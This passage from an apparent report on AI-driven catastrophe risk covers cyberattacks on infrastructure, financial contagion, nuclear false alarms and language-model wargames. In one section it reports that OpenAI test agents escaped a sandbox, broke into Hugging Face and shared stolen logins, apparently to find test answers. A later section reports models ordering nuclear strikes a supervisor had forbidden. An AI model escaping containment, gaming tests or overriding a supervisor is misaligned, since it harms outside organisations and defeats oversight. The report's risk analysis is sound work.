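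An outage would last longer if the attack broke equipment than if it only switched equipment off. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and the attacker's AI would not have to do anything more during that time.

Even if the physical barriers hold as well as before, more attempts can mean more disasters. Suppose an attack has to succeed at all four steps in the table, with probabilities p₁ to p₄. With N attempts, the expected number of long outages is

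N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

With 1,000 attempts and successive chances of 50, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the expected number of outages is 0.5. If AI raises the first two chances to 90 and 60 per cent and makes attempts ten times as common, the expected number is 27. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out timing. Utilities could lend one another crews and parts if 27 outages were scattered over a year, but not if they all happened on one night.

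### NotPetya and its route across borders

The 2017 NotPetya attack is the best-measured case of a cyberattack that spread far beyond its target. On 27 June, hackers from Russian military intelligence used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send malicious software to its users. The software looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The American and British governments blamed Russia the following February and said the attack was directed at Ukraine.

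NotPetya copied itself across a company's internal network, so a multinational with one infected machine in its Ukrainian office could lose computers on several continents within minutes. Microsoft had published a fix for the main Windows flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it into machines that had the fix. The branching ratio, R, was far above 1 inside many companies but probably well below 1 between them, because NotPetya did not search the wider internet for victims. The outbreak was still large because the M.E.Doc update infected so many companies at the start.

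Andy Greenberg's article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage, about 0.01 per cent of the world's output that year. The drug company Merck lost $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. In Ukraine, the attack hit six power companies, more than 22 banks and at least four hospitals in Kyiv alone, but it did not cause a national blackout. It also hit Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft.

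After the NotPetya attack, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The malware had wiped every copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network except one, which luckily survived on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff worked without their usual systems during the recovery, and the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said shipping volumes fell by only 20 per cent.

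NotPetya could only follow instructions written in advance, whereas an AI agent could look for another route when one failed, including a route from one company to the next. If the agent ran on a commercial model, the provider could cut off its access, but an attacker could avoid this by running a downloaded model.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

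Defenders had only a short head start. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned a broad release but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

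Finding a flaw early helps only if someone then fixes it, and a published fix protects nobody until customers install it. For a hospital with a steady flow of updates,

flaws still open = new fixes per month × average months to install one.

If 20 important fixes arrive each month and the hospital takes three months to install each one, about 60 flaws are unfixed at any time. If AI doubles the number of fixes to 40 a month, the hospital has to install each one within six weeks to stay at 60. It also has to test each fix, since a hurried update can crash the computers, as CrowdStrike's did.

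### The supermarket attacks of autumn 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrosting settings on refrigeration equipment at about 700 French shops and other food retail sites. Large amounts of food spoiled, and at least 15 sites had fires. The main primary source, CERT-FR's French government report *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), blames Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It links the same operation to attacks on small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate. According to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026), Iran had not publicly responded by the evening of publication. Iran routinely denies carrying out such attacks.

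The attack physically disrupted part of the food supply but did not cause a shortage. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that it affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and posed no risk to food supplies (Charlton and Durbin, 2026, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*). At one chain, Coopérative U, most of the 80 affected shops kept their refrigeration working. Directors of the affected retailers said losses could reach tens of millions of euros, according to *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the security firm Sekoia.

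A second wave of attacks, which CERT-FR's report does not cover, began on the night of 1 to 2 November and hit businesses, including British meat suppliers, in at least 11 European countries. Attackers also reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service to heat to 110°C, but Sekoia reports that staff intervened. Spoiled blood could have caused problems for hospitals that were not themselves attacked.

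The attacks are better evidence that equipment was neglected than that AI was involved. CERT-FR based its attribution on shared infrastructure, familiar scanning tools and traces of Persian, and its report does not mention AI. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer whose controllers the attackers used, said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. Poireault (2026) reports in *I spoke to the team who saw the French supermarket hack coming* that flaws that would allow such an attack had been known for more than a year. Harding (2026) reports in *UK cyber chief warns 'upgrade your tech defences' after supermarket hacks* that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said AI was helping hostile states and criminals. But Horne also blamed underinvestment, and the evidence for that is much stronger in this case.

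Most of the harm came from the same kind of weakness in many places. This was a common-cause failure, because the shops did not infect one another, and an attacker set it off on purpose. Such failures are worse than accidental ones because attackers can choose to strike when fewer staff are around to notice, such as on a Sunday night.

### OpenAI's test models enter Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models working as agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently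 to find material that would help them solve the tests.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff connect it to a test but decide not to stop the test.
- **5 July:** staff find that agents have taken over an internal service and take it offline. OpenAI makes changes and resumes the tests two days later.
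- **8 July:** agents start reaching the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces a breach.
- **19 July:** OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network.
- **20 July:** it connects this to Hugging Face, tells the company and begins to contain the agents.
- **21 July:** it makes the incident public.

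OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice a problem, and another day to identify its own models as the likely cause. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. They also exploited one other outside service. OpenAI's customer data was unharmed, and its products kept working normally. The company has accepted that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

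The incident had the beginnings of a cascade. Each failed barrier gave the agents access to the next, and agents in one test passed stolen login details to agents in others. But OpenAI describes a single group of agents breaking into successive systems, rather than one organisation's failure disabling the next, so the incident is best described as a breach that spread between organisations.

OpenAI deserves little credit for containing the incident, since it took its first containment measures a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. The damage probably stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for answers to a test and had no reason to disrupt anything. An attacker using the same agents for a different goal might have tampered with files that thousands of developers download into their own products, which would have spread the attack beyond Hugging Face.

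### A weakness in widely used cryptography

Backup suppliers and separate networks give much less protection if the shared flaw is in the mathematics behind cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a private connection over the internet and lets a device check that an update comes from its maker. Most of it has relied on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A practical way to break both would expose banks, hospitals and utilities in every country at the same time, however well each had secured its own computers.

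On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

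The statement did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Outsiders cannot check the companies' reassurance without knowing which methods are affected. But American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though they asked industry to upgrade quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British officials agreed that there was no immediate threat.

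Whether "no immediate threat" is good enough depends on how long the change takes. A rule that security planners take from the mathematician Michele Mosca says there is a problem if

x + y > z,

where x is how long data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to change the cryptography, and z is how long it will be until attackers can break the old kind. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years, and which needs three years to change over, is already late if attackers will succeed in twelve. They can collect encrypted data now and read it then.

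Forged software updates threaten essential services more directly than the exposure of old secrets, which would harm many people but would not stop a water pump. An attacker could forge the signature on an update and send false software to equipment that accepts it as genuine. The forged signature is useless once the equipment has stopped trusting the old signature method, so this danger arises if y > z. Manual controls would still work, as they did in Ukraine and Aliquippa, but far more places might need them at once.

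The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing research down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling. It says researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but keep looking, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in defence of their own work. Both companies have an interest in continuing that work, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

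If a rival will find a weakness anyway, defenders gain from finding it first. But each discovery also creates something to steal and confirms to rivals that the weakness exists. The gain depends on whether utilities and hospitals use the extra time to change their cryptography. The US government has moved its own deadline for completing this change forward, from 2035 to 2030, but devices that organisations buy today may keep the same cryptography for years.

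The new standards could also have weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate AI-assisted results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The company said the method did not break the standards in practice but left it "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Goldwasser notes that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. Still, moving the whole world from one shared method to another would leave a common cause of failure in place. Otto reports advice to build systems that can change their cryptography without disrupting service.

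Earlier in the year, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought it lucky that designers were already choosing new cryptographic standards, because AI could expose the weak candidates before anyone relied on them. In July, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, without affecting any system in use. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all of the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, which would leave no secure alternative.

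### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the expected targets. The companies also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of the signatories sell AI for this purpose. In June, intelligence agencies had made a similar forecast, that such attacks could be months rather than years away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

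Defenders do have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and companies such as Anthropic can give them a new model before attackers get it. Once a flaw is fixed and everyone has installed the update, attackers cannot use it, however good their AI is.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property and having a computer check the proof, could give defenders a more lasting advantage. The work has traditionally been slow, and the proofs for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. If AI made such proofs much faster to produce, defenders could use them on far more software. An attacker with a better model would still gain nothing by searching the verified code for the kind of flaw that the proof rules out.

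A proof covers only the chosen property, often only for inputs within stated limits. It does not stop anyone from leaving a password in public, which is how the agents in July obtained logins for Hugging Face accounts. It also does not help a shop whose refrigerators run on software the manufacturer has stopped updating.

The benefits of AI are therefore likely to be uneven. A large technology company can pay specialists to find and fix flaws in its own code, but a small waterworks may have nobody to install the fixes it receives and may run equipment that cannot be updated. Large technology companies could become safer while attacks on small utilities, clinics and food suppliers become more common, because attackers can now try targets that were once not worth the effort.

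Those organisations can still take their equipment off the public internet, without using AI. Within days of the October attack, the number of publicly reachable Danfoss refrigeration controllers in France fell by 71 per cent (Poireault, 2026, *France: Internet-Exposed Danfoss Controllers Drop 71% After Attack*). But thousands of refrigeration devices were still exposed on 15 October (Jones, 2026, *Thousands of refrigerator devices remain exposed following French cyberattack*), and the second wave came less than three weeks later.

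## Financial panics and frozen markets

A bank can fail without anyone attacking its systems, simply because enough of its customers expect it to. Banks, funds and insurers owe one another money, own many of the same investments and react to one another's sales, so trouble at one firm can reach others within minutes.

### Why finance spreads shocks

Debt is the simplest link between financial firms. If a bank fails while it owes money to an insurer, the insurer takes a loss too. Trouble can also pass through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyers and sellers and pays if one of them can't. A clearing house that mishandled one member's default could harm the other banks that use it, according to *Exploring cross-sectoral interconnections in resolution planning* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks that cross borders.

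Firms that owe one another nothing can still do one another harm if they own the same assets. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money, borrows $90 and buys $100 of bonds. If the price falls by 1 per cent, the fund has $99 of bonds and only $9 of its own money. To get back to a ratio of ten to one, it has to sell $9 of bonds, and those sales push the price down again. Let L be the ratio of assets to own money, m the share of all these bonds that such funds hold, and p the percentage by which the price falls when funds sell 1 per cent of the bonds. Each fall then leads to another that is R times as large, where

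R = (L − 1) × m × p.

With L = 10, m = 10 per cent and p = 0.5, R is 0.45, and an initial fall of 0.5 per cent grows to about 0.9 per cent. If the funds hold 20 per cent of the bonds, R is 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to about 5 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the branching ratio, with price falls in place of failed machines.

Forced selling in one market does not always spread to others. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds reducing their debts contributed to a recent rise in French government borrowing costs, but the effect on other markets was limited.

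### AI traders selling together

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how quickly automated trades can trigger more automated trades. American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two American market regulators traced the crash to a fund company that began selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index at 14:32. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

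At 14:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, though some individual shares traded for as little as a penny in the following minutes. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the fund company's program caused. The programs didn't need to be intelligent to do damage together, and each followed simple rules that made sense on their own.

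Traders built on language models could react to news as well as prices, and several research groups have tested whether they copy one another. Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment with models in place of people. In the experiment, traders take turns buying, selling or holding an asset of unknown value. Each has a private hint, which is usually right, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint to follow the crowd is herding. The models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading. However, Hansen and Lee made the models herd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where following the crowd was profitable.

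This result is reassuring about contagion but provides little evidence about common-cause failure, because each trader in the experiment had a separate hint. A thousand real funds might give the same news story to the same model and all receive advice to sell.

Newer simulations partly support that worry. The survey reports that agents with similar instructions behaved alike in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* and that models copied analysts' ratings when they saw them in Fin-Bias. In TwinMarket, a simulated market with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread until it produced self-fulfilling bubbles. Other results are evidence against it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites one study in which markets of language models kept prices close to the asset's real value, with smaller bubbles than people produce, and another in which the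 models' reasoning was about as limited as people's.

No study in the survey measured herding among AI agents in a live market. Supervisors would need records from many firms to measure it, but nearly all existing studies cover a single firm's system or a simulation.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could make a stressed market more volatile if they all responded alike to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. The Bank is studying this kind of herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. The work includes whether to add circuit breakers or "kill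 switches" for malfunctioning models, according to a Hong Kong report, now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026).

Agents could also worsen a crash if they stop trading. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, listed collusion and threats to liquidity among the dangers of AI trading (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is how easily people can sell without moving the price much. If the agents that normally buy all withdraw at the first sign of trouble, even a modest sale can cause a large fall.

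### False news and runs on banks

A run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans. If all the depositors want their money today, the bank has to sell the loans immediately, perhaps for 20 per cent less than they are worth. The sale raises $76 million, which brings the bank's cash to $86 million, and the last depositors in the queue lose $14 million. So even a depositor who knows the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw early if others might.

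The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was the fastest large bank run until then. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and talked to one another online. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that Friday. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days before it failed in 2008.

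The American authorities announced on Sunday 12 March that they would protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which they had just closed. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend other banks the face value of their government bonds, so that they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss. These measures calmed most depositors, although another large bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May.

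True news set off that run, and AI did not start it, but a convincing fake might start another. In 2025 the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 British bank customers AI-made claims that a bank's deposits were unsafe. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 per cent said somewhat likely. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do with their savings, particularly if the bank and its regulator had already denied the story.

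Real episodes have been milder. In May 2019 a false rumour on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank in London to empty their safe-deposit boxes, but the bank survived. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, coincided with a fall of about 0.3 per cent in American shares, which recovered within minutes of official denials. False claims are much more dangerous when they are close to the truth. If a fake announcement of losses at Silicon Valley Bank had appeared a week before the real one, it would have described a real weakness, and the bank could not have disproved it by publishing its accounts.

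AI agents might also make the withdrawals. Companies could tell their agents to move cash whenever a bank looked unsafe, and thousands of agents might read the same false report at once. This is conjecture, but such a run would leave regulators much less time to respond if payments ran around the clock. During the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, regulators had Thursday night to prepare after the bank closed, and then the weekend to design a rescue.

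### When payments stop

An attack or outage can start a panic without any false news. If several banks rely on the same provider and it fails, those banks can't send or receive payments. Companies waiting for money then can't pay their own bills, and people who can't see their balances may wonder whether their money is still there. When service returns, they may withdraw it, including from banks that the failure didn't affect.

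Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, emphasised this possibility in an August 2026 letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. FSB (2026) summarised the letter as saying that the "most immediate concern" about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was its effect on cyber risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes Bailey's request that financial firms and their technology suppliers prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also asked that they be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

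Bailey also argued that one country's weak defences could harm others. According to the letter, "AI will not respect national borders," and differences between countries in law, cyber skills and ability to recover could themselves become a weakness (Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

The letter gives a regulator's judgement about the future and does not report a financial crisis that AI caused. Martin noted at the time that software companies were publishing more fixes, but attackers had not yet widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October, states that in more than 70 per cent of the cases reported so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw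 before attackers used it. That share has more than doubled since 2021, though AI may not account for the whole increase.

A small version of the first step happened on 20 October, a week after their article, when a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut, along with services at several other firms. FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by the head of the European Union's authority for failing banks, describes lost services but no rush to withdraw money.

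Corrupted records would be much harder to deal with than a few hours without service. The British government's 2026 risk register, which Martin describes, includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite data at the centre of the financial system and repairs take years. People who no longer trusted their balances could then withdraw large sums. According to the FSB speech, if money is leaving a bank whose records are unreliable, the authorities cannot tell whether the bank is failing. They may let it get worse while they wait for good data, or destroy a sound bank by closing it on the basis of bad data.

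Precautions can also cause disruption. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, notes that if a provider shut down a shared service as a precaution, several firms could lose it at once. Cutting a connection to stop an attacker can therefore stop payments, just as the attack could.

### A crash in AI investment

AI could also contribute to a financial crisis even if every model worked as intended. Investors have put enormous sums into data centres and chips, and some will lose money if profits come later or are smaller than expected. The Bank of England's Bailey raised both possibilities in November (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)).

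The way AI companies finance one another could spread the losses. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to spend the money on the chip maker's products. If the developer runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both the value of its stake and the sales it was counting on. The chip maker's lenders then have reason to worry. Vamvakidis and Wu examined 14 such circular deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. In the August letter, Bailey also expressed concern about the growing investment links between AI companies and large cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

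How far a crash spreads depends largely on how much of the investment was funded by borrowing. When internet shares collapsed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses, and the American recession that followed was mild. In 2008, the losses fell on heavily indebted banks. AI companies are now borrowing more. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and around 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

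The Bank's November report calls the financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", but says the British financial system has been resilient through repeated swings in expectations about AI profits. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, the world's banks held up overall, but banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets fell below the required level of capital, compared with 18 per cent a year earlier.

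A crash after an AI investment boom is awkward to classify as a catastrophe "from" generative AI. The boom would not have happened without the technology, but the failure would be in investors' forecasts and debts. Limits on borrowing might therefore prevent such a crash, while safer models would not. The crash could later become an AI failure if it bankrupted a provider whose models banks and hospitals needed every day.

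### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 James van Geelen and Alap Shah of Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a thought experiment in which AI's success damages the economy. AI agents replace well-paid office workers, who then spend less and struggle to pay their mortgages. Software companies lose business to the agents and default on loans from private lenders. American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 falls 38 per cent from its peak. Output keeps growing, but the gains do not reach most consumers.

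The argument is weakest on what happens to the gains. Extra output is also income for someone, mainly the owners of AI companies. Suppose workers lose $100 billion in wages, of which they would have spent $90 billion, and owners gain the same amount but spend only $40 billion. Spending falls by $50 billion unless the owners invest the rest, or the government taxes it and pays it out. Some fall in spending is plausible, but a collapse requires that neither happens on a sufficient scale. *The Economist* said the report's economics were wrong, and a *Financial Times* headline called them "extreme and improbable".

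News reports linked the essay to falls in the shares of large technology and financial companies, even though its authors had clearly said it was a scenario and not a prediction. Share prices move for many reasons, so the size of the essay's effect is uncertain. If the reports are right, a text can make investors sell without deceiving them.

Even if the scenario played out as described, the crisis would be similar in size to that of 2007–09. American unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in 2009, and the S&P 500 fell by 57 per cent between October 2007 and March 2009.

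### Trading halts, central-bank lending and deposit insurance

A trading halt gives people time to check the news and look for bargains. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent during the day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. A halt works best against a fall with no lasting cause, like the flash crash. It can't reverse a real loss in companies' value, and it can hasten a fall if traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had closed the market early twice in four days.

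Central banks can relieve a shortage of cash by lending. A bank hands over bonds or loans as security and borrows enough to pay its customers without selling assets in a hurry. In the example of the bank with $95 million in loans, this would avoid losing $19 million in a rushed sale. But banks have to set up the arrangements beforehand. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared enough of its assets as security and could not borrow quickly enough when the run began. A loan also cannot rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts, as might happen after a crash in AI investment.

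Governments can lend to a failing bank while they reorganise it, but only four of 19 jurisdictions fully met the international standard for such funding, according to the FSB speech. Vamvakidis and Wu write that high public debt and renewed inflation make governments much less able to support the economy than in earlier crises.

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run by promising customers their money back if the bank fails. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. About 94 per cent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit, so the authorities had to extend the protection during the crisis. Insurance also doesn't help someone who needs to buy food while payments are down, and the insurer needs accurate records to know whom to repay.

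All these tools depend on working computers and reliable data. If an attack destroyed a bank's records, the bank could restore them only from clean copies that the attacker could not reach.

### How far a severe crisis is from the threshold

Estimates of deaths from the 2008 financial crisis add up to about 300,000. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is more than 2,500 times higher. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014) estimated that the crisis led to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. Maruthappu and colleagues (2016) linked it to about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, and Friedman and Schady (2009) expected 30,000 to 50,000 more infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. These estimates are uncertain and use different methods, so the total is rough. In the United States, life expectancy rose during the worst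 years of the Great Depression, although suicides increased.

A financial crisis does not destroy farms, mills or power stations. It could kill hundreds of millions of people only if a lack of money or credit stopped food and medicine from moving for months and governments failed to distribute them by other means. People can improvise ways to pay for months. When a labour dispute closed the main Irish banks from May to November 1970, the public kept trading with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew.

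A modern supermarket chain would find that harder, because it doesn't know its customers and orders its stock by computer. Ireland also still had cash in circulation and trading partners with working banks. A worldwide loss of payments would therefore do far more harm than the Irish closure did. It could become catastrophic if it coincided with a long power failure or a war, but most deaths would then come from the loss of food, water and medical care.

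## War and pandemics started or worsened by AI

Wars and epidemics can go on for years once they start, because each army responds to the other's attacks and a pathogen multiplies in the people it infects. A small contribution from AI could therefore be enough to cause a disaster. One false warning from an AI system might start a war, or a few weeks of laboratory advice might help someone start an outbreak, and turning off every AI system afterwards would not stop either one. AI could also worsen a war or epidemic that it did not start, by weakening the response.

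War and pandemics are also the routes that could most clearly kill a tenth of humanity. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of the people alive in the fourteenth century, and a large nuclear war could kill as large a share today, mostly through hunger.

### From a false warning to a launch

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. A leader might have under ten minutes to decide how to respond. On 9 November 1979, software for a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

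Generative AI could enter this chain before anyone gives an order. A model that summarises intelligence might describe a military exercise as preparation for an attack, or it might draft a list of options that leaves out waiting. According to a podcast from the national security website Lawfare, supporters of such tools expect them to identify real threats faster than people can and to help a president make an almost impossible decision. The podcast's objection is that in past near misses the automated systems failed and people chose not to escalate. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

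AI could even make warnings more accurate and still increase the danger. The expected number of false warnings that people act on is

f × m,

where f is the number of false warnings and m is the chance that people fail to recognise one. Suppose there are two false warnings per decade and people miss one in 1,000. If AI halves the number of warnings, but staff trust it so much that they miss one in 100, the danger is five times greater.

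Automatic retaliation would leave no time for someone like Petrov to reconsider. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed its leaders, though it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. Automation can still appeal to governments that want to deter enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found in survey experiments that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

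Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the launch order but not the advice behind it. In September 2025, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Experts also told Hirsh that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons were getting harder to keep separate. For example, a tool meant only for conventional targeting might recommend a strike on a base that also holds nuclear missiles.

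### Nuclear war and the food supply

In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Researchers call this "nuclear winter" when it is severe. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would die in the attacks and how many more would starve by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food.

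| Weapons used | Deaths in the attacks | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small weapons, India and Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 small weapons, India and Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million |
| 4,400 larger weapons, United States, Russia and allies | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the largest war, the attacks themselves would cause fewer than half of the 800 million deaths usually used as the threshold. Deaths from hunger bring the total above that threshold in both the second and third rows.

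Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated an exchange of 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause long-lasting cooling. Robock and others replied that the simulation assumed too little fuel in the cities. Countries could prevent many of the deaths if they kept sharing grain. The effects of the war don't depend on what started it, so AI could cause a famine just by triggering the war.

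### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models handle such crises by having them play national leaders. The study ran 150 simulations with five models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

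All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the scenario that began peacefully. Each simulation contained nearly 600 actions, so that rate means an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. The highest rate, about 7 per cent, came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

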